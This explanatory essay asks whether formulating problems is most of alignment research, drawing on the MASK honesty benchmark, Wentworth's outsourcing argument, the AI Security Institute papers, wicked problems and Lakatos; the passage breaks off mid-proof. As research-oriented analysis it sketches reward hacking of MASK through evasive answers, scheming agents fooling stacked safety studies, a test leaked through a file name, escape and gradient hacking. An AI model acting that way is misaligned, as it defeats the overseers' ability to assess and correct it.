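# Is problem formulation most of the work in alignment research?

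## What does it mean to say that formulating the problem is most of the work?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that act as their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The field most wants to prevent a loss of control, which Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes as AI systems seeking power in ways that neither users nor designers intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people avoid that situation, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task), and do so with superintelligent agents whose main abilities they can safely use. He sets aside stricter standards, such as safety that lasts forever or that a developer can maintain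 while competing with extremely incautious rivals. A researcher who adopts one of those standards is working on a different problem, even though it is also called alignment.

Problem formulation turns a concern too broad to test by experiment into a question with defined concepts, a stated scope and a way to tell whether an answer succeeds. Some researchers hold that this step is most of alignment research. The view has practical consequences because AI agents now work on alignment problems that people have stated for them. Such an agent, usually called an automated alignment researcher, proposes alignment methods, runs experiments and revises the methods based on the results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that work on one open problem, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes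 agents that work on ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy.

A research project has roughly five stages. A researcher chooses a topic, formulates a problem within it, proposes ideas for solving it, runs experiments or writes proofs, and checks and interprets the results. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, use a similar scheme for information theory, with four stages: formulation, solution, verification and articulation. They include in formulation identifying a question, delimiting its scope and explaining why an answer would matter. They call a problem human-formulated when people specify it well enough that the AI system only has to seek a solution. Choosing honesty as a topic falls well short of that, because a topic doesn't set a task that a solver could succeed or fail at.

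### What a task statement contains

The written result of formulation is a task statement: the goal, materials, constraints, budget and success test that a solver receives. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, gives a formal version. He writes a problem as a list of seven components, P = ⟨X, Y, φ, q, ω, B, D⟩:

- X is the set of inputs, the tasks that a solver may face, such as a bug report or a research question.
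- Y is the set of admissible solutions, such as a patch, a paper or an optimized program.
- φ assigns measurable features to each task, for instance the number of subtasks or the performance of a fixed reference agent on similar tasks.
- q is the true quality of a solution, on one or more dimensions such as correctness, novelty and cost.
- ω is the rule that combines those dimensions into a single number, so that one can rank solutions.
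- B is the budget, a hard limit in tokens, dollars, time or operations.
- D is the task distribution, which says how often each task comes up. In practice it is usually a fixed benchmark.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the task is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The solution is a training method, and the budget is time and money. The success test is the "performance gap recovered", a fraction that is 0 when the strong model only matches the weak one and 1 when it does as well as it would with correct labels.

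Akhbari notes that nobody can compute q in practice, so a solver works with an evaluator, e, a measurable proxy for a property that can't be measured directly. He calls the distance |ω(e) − ω(q)| the proxy-quality gap. He treats q as part of the problem and e as part of the research system. However, a task statement for an agent has to contain e, because the agent needs something to aim at. Whoever writes the statement therefore chooses e, which determines the size of a gap that the solver cannot measure. The tuple also has no component for why the question matters, which Tian and Narayanan count as part of formulation. A solver can do without that explanation until it meets a case the statement doesn't cover.

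### From "make the model honest" to a score

To turn a goal like "make the model honest" into a research problem, researchers have to settle many questions, including what counts as a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this goal into a test with a numerical score in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first separated honesty from accuracy. A model is accurate when its belief matches the facts. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to take it as true. A model that states a false belief is therefore inaccurate, but it isn't lying.

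To use this definition, researchers need a way to find out what a model believes. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. They leave aside whether language models have beliefs in the human sense. For a proposition such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", they ask the model a neutral question three times and add two indirect questions as a check.

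To put pressure on the model's honesty, human contributors wrote situations in which honesty conflicts with another goal, such as a press statement that would read better with a false figure. The six kinds of prompt include some that call for invented statistics, some that present a partial draft already containing falsehoods, and some that test whether the model stands by a falsehood it told earlier. The researchers keep 500 of the 1,500 examples from the solver during the work. They use these as a held-out test to detect overfitting, by checking whether a result carries over to examples the solver hasn't seen.

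To score the answers, a second language model reads each one and records which value it gives to the proposition. A program then compares the answer given under pressure with the tested model's belief. The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), the share of examples on which the tested model does not lie.

Ren and colleagues publish their choices in full, but a solver can start work without knowing them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), a paper on raising honesty by adjusting a model's internal activations, summarizes the benchmark in one paragraph. The summary covers the elicited beliefs and the pressure, but not how the benchmark treats evasive answers. The table lists such decisions, none of which is visible in the score.

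| Decision in the formulation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Count false statements only, and ignore omissions | A model that misleads by withholding a fact loses nothing |
| Build the intent to deceive into the scenarios and do not test for it | A false answer under pressure counts as a lie whatever produced it |
| Treat inconsistent answers to neutral questions as "no belief" | The example cannot yield a lie |
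| Treat evasion and refusal as something other than a lie | A vague answer scores as well as an honest one |
| Require, when filtering prompts, that a prompt draw a deceptive response | The lie rate describes selected hard cases and says little about ordinary use |
| Exclude fiction, contested topics and direct orders to lie | Honesty in those settings stays outside the measure |
| Let a language model read the answers | On 150 examples, results agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time |
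| Have the lead authors remove or improve examples they did not find compelling | The final set depends on their judgement |
| Score one run of each prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies on 26.6% of examples in one run, and on 42.1% if any lie in ten runs counts |

The rule for scoring evasion and missing beliefs is enough to reverse a ranking. Among the models of early 2025 that Ren and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate, at 13.1%. Its honesty score, which counts every response except a lie, is therefore 86.9%, against 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If only explicitly honest responses counted, Claude would rank higher, with 47.6% against Llama's 13.9%. Llama evaded, refused or had no consistent belief on the remaining 73% of examples.

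An agent told to raise this score has an outcome-gradable problem, meaning that a program can score any proposed solution by its result. The agent can hill-climb, using the scores of earlier trials to guide later ones. But it could also reach a perfect score by training the model to answer every pressured question with "some people say", which the benchmark classes as non-committal. That would be reward hacking, or raising a score in a way that doesn't serve its purpose, and the score alone doesn't rule it out. The paper also reports a separate check of its formulation, in which GPT-4o was asked afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the claim that the benchmark detects lies, but it doesn't address evasion.

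*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when it has clear criteria of success on which experts agree, such as proving a mathematical result. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, for example, even if they cannot say exactly how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is also systematically flawed. Raising a MASK score is a crisp task, but deciding whether a higher score means a more honest model is a fuzzy one. Once the problem is formulated as raising the score, the solver no longer sees that decision, but it still has to be made. Bowkis and colleagues consider this unavoidable in alignment, where research has to rely on proxies.

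### Four quantities that "most" can refer to

The claim that formulation is "most" of the work is incomplete without a unit of measurement. Tian and Narayanan advise against reporting a percentage split between human and machine contributions in papers because the figure depends on what one measures. A contribution that took little time or fills few lines of a proof may be the most original part, or the one on which the result depends. The same objection applies to a percentage split between stages of research. For alignment, four quantities are worth distinguishing.

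The easiest way to measure work is to count hours. The MASK team trained its contributors, required them to pass a quiz, reviewed their early submissions and audited a random 10% of the finished tasks. All of this is part of formulation, and most of it was more time-consuming than difficult. A step's difficulty is how likely a competent person is to fail at it, and nearly everyone may fail at a step that takes only an afternoon.

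Scarcity concerns how many people can do a step at all. A step can hold up a whole field even if it is routine for the few people with the judgement to do it. The evidence does not clearly show that formulation is the scarce step. Wen and colleagues write that exciting research directions in alignment far outnumber the researchers to work on them, which suggests a shortage of people to pursue questions. But a direction is less specific than a task statement, and the people who can turn a direction into a task may be the scarce ones.

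The last quantity is contribution to the value of the result, where the case for formulation is strongest. Ren and colleagues argue that earlier honesty benchmarks often measured accuracy instead. Across the 27 models they tested, accuracy rises with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score falls (−0.60), so a developer using the older definition would conclude that larger models are more honest. The negative correlation also depends on definitions. It weakens after excluding examples on which a model has no belief, and disappears after also counting a lie in any of ten runs. The definition of honesty therefore determines what the measurements mean. Even so, value can't be divided neatly into shares. Tian and Narayanan describe a human reduction that makes possible a lemma by an AI system, which in turn makes possible the rest of a human proof. Removing any one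 of these parts would leave little of the result.

### Two claims in one

The thesis contains two claims that need different evidence. Claim A is that formulating the problem is most of the substantive work in alignment research. Claim B is that, once a problem is stated precisely, the remaining work is therefore easy and people could hand it to AI agents.

Claim A can be true while much work remains, because a small share of a very large total can still be large. If a problem takes ninety years to formulate and ten to solve, formulation takes most of the hours, but solving the problem still takes a decade of expert labour. The two claims are easy to confuse because a larger share for formulation leaves a smaller share for everything else. The same distinction applies to difficulty. If formulation is the hardest stage, the other stages are easier than it is, but they may still be too hard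 for anyone now working.

B follows from A only if a precisely stated problem is easy to solve. Fermat's Last Theorem was precisely stated but hard to prove. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The concepts are defined, the scope is complete, and mathematicians agree that either a valid proof or a single counterexample would settle it. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995, together with a paper written with Richard Taylor that supplied a missing step.

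A defender of claim B can answer that the margin note was not yet the right formulation. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of cubic equations, which gave mathematicians a far better question to work on. This answer is somewhat persuasive, but it supports claim A. Wiles then worked on the better question for about seven years before he announced a proof, and that proof had a gap. So even if the restatement supplied much of the substance, the remaining work was not easy.

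In the formal scheme, too, how precisely a task is stated is independent of how hard it is. Akhbari gives "write a data-loading script" and "discover a sorting algorithm and prove it" as two tasks of the same formal type, which only the features φ tell apart. The script is easy to write once the task is formulated, but formulating it is no great achievement either, so easy remaining work doesn't show that the formulation was hard. In alignment, the two remedies that Ren and colleagues tried on their own benchmark give slight evidence that the work left after formulation is not easy. An instruction to be honest raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%, and a method that adjusts internal representations raised them by 6.6% and 13.1%. Neither came close to eliminating lies, but both were baselines tested on old models, not a sustained attempt.

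Claim B may still be generally true of alignment problems, even if it is not a law about all problems. For that, agents would have to be good at the kind of task that formulation produces. Separability would also have to hold, meaning that one party can formulate a problem and another can solve it without loss. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt separability, arguing that tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches a model for misbehaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results.

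## Why do some researchers hold that alignment's main difficulty lies in the question?

The view that alignment's difficulty lies in its questions rests on three arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. The first starts from confused concepts, the second from people who commission work they don't understand, and the third from properties that nobody can measure directly. The arguments also have different implications for claim A, that formulation is most of the work, and claim B, that a precise problem statement leaves only easy work for AI agents.

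### Confused concepts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on risks from advanced AI before most academics took an interest, has long held that alignment lacks the concepts it needs. In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, explained how a field might acquire them. Philosophers first discuss a question in vague terms, mathematicians then give part of it an exact form, and engineers build something from the mathematics. For example, philosophers asked for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it impossible without experiments. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that people can sometimes infer causes from data alone, and engineers then wrote software that does so in seconds.

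John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the same case in *Research Hamming Questions*, a list of prompts for scientists choosing what to work on. One prompt concerns a concept's "true name", his term for a formulation that stays useful in new cases. Most people in a field may sense that a concept is important without knowing how to formulate it this way. Until someone finds that formulation, they use proxies that work only in some cases.

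Correlation is a familiar proxy for causation, and a made-up example shows how it fails. Suppose that half of all days are hot. Ice cream sells well on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool ones. The chance of a drowning at a certain beach is 10% on a hot day and 2% on a cool one, whatever people eat. Someone then drowns on 9.2% of the days with good sales and on 2.8% of the days with poor sales, so sales predict drownings quite well. A council that banned ice cream would still save nobody. Pearl's notation keeps the two matters apart. P(y | x) is the chance of y when someone observes x, while P(y | do(x)) is the chance of y when someone brings x about. If the weather, z, is the only common cause of sales and drownings, then

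P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

In the example, this comes to 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 6%, whether the council forces sales up or down. Correlation was adequate while people only observed, but it misled them once they acted on it, and an AI agent that optimises a measure is always acting on it.

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written when he led MIRI, Nate Soares (2018) calls the search for such formulations "deconfusion", which he describes as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he no longer had this trouble. He was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, but he could learn the coherent concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

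In Soares's view, people who think about alignment are still in the ten-year-old's position. Some dangers seem to arise only when an AI system reasons about the real world, which a chess program doesn't do. But it is hard to say what counts as reasoning about the real world. It can't require a correct physical picture of the world, because ancient people reasoned without one. Perhaps it means building a small internal model of all of reality, but then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's belief in forest spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard doesn't. Soares can't answer this, and he suspects that the question is confused.

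The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers lack precise versions of alignment's central concepts, such as optimisation, goals and reasoning about the real world.
2. Without them, any task they state has to rely on proxies, which fail when a powerful system optimises for them.
3. People find it much harder to make a vague concept precise, without losing part of it, than to use the concept afterwards.
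4. Therefore the main difficulty of alignment lies in finding the right question.

Soares cites evolution in support of the second premise. It selected for genes that spread, but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Muehlhauser supports the third with the example of Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of observations from every computer program that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter programs. Some sophisticated thinkers called it a perfect theory of induction, and he thinks they were wrong for subtle reasons. One often-cited reason is that the theory places the predictor outside the world it predicts, while a real AI system is part of that world.

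### Progress before the theory

Many fields advanced while their foundations were unclear. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, made this point in 2017 in reply to a speaker who had compared machine learning to alchemy. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and radio before information theory. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. Quanta Magazine (2021) gives a similar account of thermodynamics, in which the laws of energy and entropy became apparent only after a long and confusing period of building and improving steam engines.

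Soares's own examples partly support this reply. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following intuitions he could express only in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and condensed their content into a few equations. Archimedes did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before anyone formalized it. Soares concludes that researchers build properly and quickly once they can pass precise ideas to one another, which seems right. Still, Faraday's experiments supplied much of what Maxwell formulated. MIRI's 2018 research directions also involved writing software to test intuitions, so the institute didn't expect to finish formulating the problem before it started to build.

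The reply works when people can see failures and survive them. After a boiler burst, engineers could examine the pieces and design a better boiler. Soares worries about systems so powerful that a single failure might be final, and he argues that stronger forces have to be aimed more precisely. The reply holds well for today's models. Ren and colleagues, for example, built a useful honesty test without a settled theory of machine belief. So the disagreement is mostly about how much people can learn about strong systems from weak ones, which the steam engine example can't settle.

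MIRI's record is hard to read as evidence either way. The institute produced several formal results, including logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Critics wrote in 2017 that they knew of no case in which a complete formal theory of reasoning had helped anyone prevent or fix a problem in an actual AI system. MIRI's leaders later felt that their research efforts had failed. Capable people could be expected to fail for years if naming the problem is very hard, but equally if alignment has no single underlying concept to find, or if the concepts will emerge from work on real systems.

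This argument mainly supports difficulty, one of the four senses of "most". It also gives some support to scarcity, since Soares writes that MIRI's earlier work could use only an unusual kind of mathematician with a very close match in research taste. It doesn't show that formulation takes the most hours, since Faraday's notes surely took longer. Soares claims less than the full conclusion when he writes that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

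The argument does little to support claim B. Muehlhauser comes closest to the claim when he says that people are fairly skilled at turning mathematics into engineering, but he adds that decades after mathematicians had stated Solomonoff induction exactly, engineers had implemented approximations of it only for very limited uses. Pearl's formula also leaves work to do, because someone still has to identify the weather as the variable to adjust for.

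### The client who doesn't know what to ask

An alignment researcher who accepts that the concepts are confused might hope that an AI system will clarify them. Wentworth argues against this hope in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. Even without the inks, the request is impossible, because at most two lines on a flat page can be perpendicular to each other, and seven would need seven dimensions. The expert tries to explain this, but the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

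Wentworth's reasoning has these steps:

1. A client who outsources intellectual work has to ask for the right thing, choose someone competent to do it, and recognise whether the result is good.
2. Each of these requires some understanding of the subject.
3. People understand very little about how to align AI systems much more capable than themselves.
4. So if they hand this work to an AI system, they will probably fail, and they may well not notice.
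5. Trial and error can't correct a failure that nobody notices.
6. Therefore the client's own understanding is the main bottleneck.

Wentworth's example is a user who asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed. A model trained only to continue text produces a likely continuation of the question, which may have nothing to do with the outcome. A colleague examines the model's internal processing and correctly reports that it is just predicting text. Their manager is reassured that the model isn't trying to deceive them and trusts the answer, but nobody has asked whether the output was an answer at all. Wentworth guesses that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. The example is dated, because developers now train models to answer questions.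 However, they do so partly by rewarding answers that human raters like, which raises the problem of choosing someone competent, since raters who can't tell expert reasoning from a good imitation will reward both.

Better software could prevent some of these errors. Wentworth recalls a story about an aircraft whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. But a designer has to know which mistake to prevent, and for alignment that again takes an expert.

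Wentworth still thinks that clients usually do better the more they understand, even if their understanding is partial. He therefore advises people who hope to outsource alignment to study it themselves first, especially how to align systems much smarter than humans. They won't learn what to ask from techniques that work only on present models.

### When checking is easier than doing

Readers of the essay objected that its argument would also imply that people can't outsource intellectual work, yet they do so constantly, and most office jobs consist of it. They said this works because a client can often be confident that work is correct without being able to do it. A later review of the essay similarly argues that if ideas were as hard to check as to invent, a person who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone of the solution, and public argument would hardly work.

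Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons. Often the client could have done the work. Sometimes the product is standard, like a simple will or a mortgage, and sometimes the real aim is only to keep up appearances. Doctors do good work for patients who can't judge it, but other doctors can. He mentioned an uncle who commissioned an app for his business and got a bad one. Another commenter pointed out that the uncle could see that the app was slow and full of bugs. His difficulty was that he couldn't tell a competent developer from an incompetent one before paying for the whole app.

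Both sides have good examples because a client can check two different things, whether the result matches the request and whether the request matches what was actually needed. The table separates these two checks.

| Work | Does the result meet the request? | Was it the right request? |
|---|---|---|
| Landing people on the Moon | Anyone can see | Yes, if the landing was itself the goal |
| Proving a stated theorem | Experts can tell, and software can if the proof is formal | Only people who know the subject can say |
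| Writing an app for a small business | The client notices bugs, but not how much better the app could be | The client finds out by using it |
| Treating an illness before controlled trials existed | Hard to tell, because many patients recover anyway | Yes, the patient wants to recover |
| Raising a model's honesty score | A program computes it | It depends on whether the score tracks honesty |
| Making a superhuman AI system safe | No direct test is safe | Researchers disagree about what to ask for |

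The objection is right about the Moon landing and the theorem. A president who knows nothing about rockets can still tell whether the astronauts came back. Computer science has a precise version of this idea. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even though finding one may take a very long time. A Sudoku puzzle can be hard to solve, for example, but a completed grid is easy to check. But these problems come with a formal statement, and the check compares the solution with that statement. Wentworth made this point in reply to a commenter who said his argument would overturn the distinction between finding and checking. He said that in practice, outsourcing most often fails because the statement doesn't match what the client wants, or because the two sides misunderstand each other.

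Some results are also harder to check than others, even when everyone accepts the request. Suppose a developer claims that no input will make a certain model lie. A single lie refutes the claim, and if an AI system finds one, anybody can verify it. A million honest answers don't establish the claim, since the next input could produce a lie. A proof would make checking easy, but nobody has one for a large language model. So people can safely outsource the search for flaws to AI systems well before they can outsource the judgement that no flaws remain.

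A third commenter noted that the problem isn't specific to AI, since people who can't recognise a good solution can't recognise one from a human researcher either. Wentworth largely agreed, and replied that human understanding grows, so people may later be able to outsource work that they can't outsource today. This limits his argument to the present state of human knowledge, which an AI system that explained its ideas well might improve. The reviewer raises this possibility too, but asks how anyone would know that the explanations remain reliable in a field where the audience can't test them. The reviewer suggests moving one step at a time, with long reflection on each proposal and strong safeguards against deception.

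Wentworth's argument partly supports claim A, since on his account the bottleneck is a shortage of people who know what to ask. The support is only partial because a client also needs the same understanding to choose an expert and to notice a failure at the end. His argument is compatible with a version of claim B, in which a client who understood alignment well enough to state the task and judge the answer could delegate a great deal. But a perfectly precise statement, such as the request for seven perpendicular lines, wouldn't be enough from a client who lacked that understanding.

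### Properties that nobody can measure directly

Even an expert client needs something to look at. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that for a sufficiently advanced AI system the thing of interest is out of view. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people to align its successor. Before releasing the next agent, the developers need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that agents rated 99% safe really are safe about 99% of the time. Their argument has the following form:

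1. Developers can't put a very capable agent in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does.
2. They therefore have to study proxies, such as honesty tests, readings of the model's internal activity, and smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave.
3. Somebody has to judge how much each result reveals about the real agent, and this is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task.
4. Somebody also has to combine the results, whose errors are correlated in ways that people don't fully know.
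5. Therefore agents that do excellent work on every crisp task could still leave developers with a badly wrong assessment.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the fourth premise can matter. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that an agent is scheming. They run ten studies, and all ten clear the agent. Each study always clears a harmless agent and mistakenly clears a scheming one 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, the odds of scheming fall from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 680,000. Now suppose the studies share an assumption about how such agents behave. It has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, every study clears a scheming agent. Each study can still have a 30% error rate overall, but the odds of scheming are now about 0.25 × 0.05, or one in 80. Developers who treated the errors as independent would underestimate the odds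 by a factor of more than 8,000, even if they carried out every study correctly.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect shared errors. AI agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers share biases, and whole fields share methods. Errors can also be dependent across a group of papers even when they look independent in any two of them. Training an agent on human approval removes the errors reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. Some of the remaining errors may look strange to a human reader. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test to the model being tested.

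In most sciences, people eventually correct errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory. Their mistake did little damage in the meantime. But if developers are too optimistic about an AI agent, they may release it before anyone finds the error.

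*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by another member of the institute's alignment team, explains this in terms of how direct and how safe feedback is. Giving a new drug to a patient yields direct evidence, but the patient may die. A test in a petri dish is safe but less informative. Research that makes AI systems more capable has useful tests in between. A developer could train a system to make money in a simulated market, then in a real one, and then by legally raising the value of a company. Each step is more direct and riskier, but even the last gives several rounds of feedback. Even a vague task like judging research ideas gets feedback, because a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score. For alignment, the direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. The safe tests may measure something else,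 such as whether research looks good to the people who evaluate it.

The note acknowledges that little of it is new, and the two texts come from the same institute, so they are better read as one argument than as two. Its weakest premise is probably that safe tests reveal too little. According to the note, this premise depends on how far lessons from present models carry over to superhuman ones and how continuous the progress between models will be. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can compare their predictions with its behaviour and correct their proxies before the next one. One reader of the note observed that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. Developers can also test their methods on models in which they have planted flaws. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on research projects that people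 finished after the agents' training data ends, where the right conclusions are already known.

These methods should help as long as wrong predictions do little harm. They don't remove the problem, because a small gain in ability can greatly change the consequences. An agent that can almost escape its developers' control gives them a useful warning, but a slightly more capable one may escape. Errors can also build up over many small steps. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%.

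### Judgement before and after the solving

Whether the measurement argument supports claim A depends on when the difficult judgements take place. For an early stage of automation, Bowkis and colleagues give people one job that belongs to formulation, setting the targets and research directions. Most of the other judgements they leave to people come later. Someone has to decide whether a result holds outside the experiment, whether an agent has improved the measured score without improving alignment, whether the experiments cover enough cases, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Carlsmith's proposal to automate the easier research first would postpone some of these decisions, but people or agents would still have to make them.

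The argument supports the case for formulation if work is measured by its contribution to value, because a flawed metric spoils every later study that optimises against it. Bowkis and colleagues expect this danger to grow once agents invent their own metrics. The argument doesn't show how many hours formulation takes. It does show that judgement is difficult, but most of that difficulty, including the hardest decisions, comes after the solving, which counts directly against claim B.

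A defender of claim A could reply that formulation, by definition, includes a way to tell whether an answer succeeds. If people struggle to interpret a result, they formulated the problem badly, so the difficulty still lies in formulation. This is often fair for a single study. The designers of an honesty test, for example, could have decided in advance how to treat evasive answers. The reply is weaker for a body of evidence, because the weight of one study depends on other studies that may not exist yet and on facts that emerge later. Bowkis and colleagues mention gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If a new agent learned to do this, every earlier paper that had set the possibility aside would become unreliable, however carefully its authors had stated their problem.

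## Can a problem be fully stated before work on the solution begins?

Handing a precisely stated problem to AI agents requires separability, meaning that one party can state the problem and another can solve it. Under strong separability, the first party states the problem once and gets back a solution. Under weak separability, the solver may also send back failures, such as a counterexample, a conflict between two requirements, or a result that passes the success test but is useless, and the first party then restates the problem. Ordering a fence along a surveyed line fits the strong form. A landowner who wants a pleasant garden can still hire a gardener, but will probably have to see several plans before knowing what to ask for. People can leave AI agents to work alone after writing the task statement only if the strong form holds.

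### Wicked problems

The best-known argument against strong separability comes from city planning. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call a problem tame if a skilled person can be given all the necessary information at the outset and can tell when the work is finished. Their examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. Choosing the route of a freeway or reducing street crime has neither property. They call such problems wicked, meaning tricky rather than immoral.

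Rittel and Webber's main illustration is poverty. A planner who defines poverty as low income then has to ask what causes low income. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem lies partly in the schools. If the cause is poor health, the problem may lie in mental health care, perhaps in a shortage of community centres or in the training of their staff. Each answer points to a treatment and changes what the planner needs to find out next. The planner would have to list every conceivable solution before writing down everything a solver might need. Rittel and Webber conclude that "The formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!"

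They apply the same reasoning to optimisation, in terms that closely fit an AI agent's task statement. An optimisation model needs a set of possible solutions, a list of constraints and a measure of performance. They regard setting these up as the wicked part, and think it very likely more essential than searching for the best solution. In Akhbari's notation, the difficulty is in specifying Y, B and the evaluator e. They were therefore making claim A about planning some fifty years ago.

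Part of the argument is weaker than it looks. A planner who traces poverty to poor mental health care has a direction for treatment, but still has to design a service that works. A planner can also state the problem without naming a cause. A government could ask for any policy that halves the number of people below a certain income within ten years, which presupposes no particular solution. But this approach depends heavily on the measure, because a cash payment in the month of the survey would satisfy it, and the government would then have to explain what it had really wanted. The argument therefore works best against measures that someone wrote without thinking about how a solver might meet them.

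Rittel and Webber don't extend their argument to the natural sciences, whose problems they describe as "definable and separable", and most alignment research at least resembles natural science. Raising a model's honesty score is a tame problem by their definition, but deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to release has several properties of a wicked problem, since no test settles the matter and developers may not get a second attempt. Rittel and Webber consider it morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely, and critics of alignment benchmarks have a similar fear.

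### Problems as constraints

The exemption for science may be too generous. In *Scientific Problems and Constraints*, Nickles asks how far a scientific problem can be equated with the constraints on a satisfactory solution, and examines blackbody radiation between 1859 and 1900. By 1981 he held that a problem consists of the constraints on its answer, plus the demand that someone find that answer. Each constraint rules out some answers, so anyone who has fully stated a problem has already partly solved it.

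The radiation problem shows how this works. A blackbody absorbs all the light that falls on it and glows when hot. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff argued that the energy it radiates at each frequency ν depends only on its temperature T, and he challenged physicists to find the function u(ν, T). In 1893 Wilhelm Wien derived a constraint from thermodynamics:

u(ν, T) = ν³ f(ν/T)

The unknown was now a function f of one variable, the ratio x = ν/T, so a complete measurement at one temperature would determine the curve at every other temperature. In 1900 Max Planck found that f(x) = a/(e^{bx} − 1), where a and b are constants. Wien's equation had both narrowed the problem and provided a substantial part of the solution.

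Yet Kirchhoff's 1859 statement of the problem remained correct. A solver who returned forty years later with Planck's formula would have done exactly what he asked, and measurements would have confirmed the formula. This suggests that "fully stated" can mean either that a statement contains everything needed to recognise a solution or that it contains everything needed to find one. Strong separability requires only enough to recognise a solution, whereas Rittel and Webber ask for both.

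No statement of the problem could have given Planck what he needed to solve it. To derive his formula, he had to treat energy as coming in discrete portions, but physicists assumed that energy varies continuously, and nobody had written this down as a constraint. *Perception of Problem Constraints* makes a related point about individuals, whose experience of earlier problems shapes the constraints they perceive in the next one, which sometimes helps them and sometimes doesn't. A solver from outside a field may therefore do better with a short statement than with a long one that includes the field's assumptions.

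### Euler's formula and its exceptions

In other cases the statement itself turns out to be wrong. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells the story of one, a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In an imaginary classroom, pupils notice that for all the regular solids

V − E + F = 2

where V is the number of vertices, or corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. They guess that this holds for every polyhedron.

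Leonhard Euler published the formula in 1750, and Lakatos thinks the key to it was the choice of concepts. More than a century earlier, René Descartes had found that the number of flat angles on the faces of a polyhedron is 2F + 2V − 4, and he knew that this is also twice the number of edges. Setting 2E equal to 2F + 2V − 4 gives Euler's formula in one line, but Descartes never did this, because he thought in terms of angles and faces and didn't treat vertices and edges as basic. This is good evidence for claim A in the sense of difficulty, since an excellent mathematician missed a trivial calculation because he hadn't asked the right question.

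The teacher then offers a proof in three steps, which the cube illustrates:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The cube now has 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. It remains to show that every such flat network gives 1.
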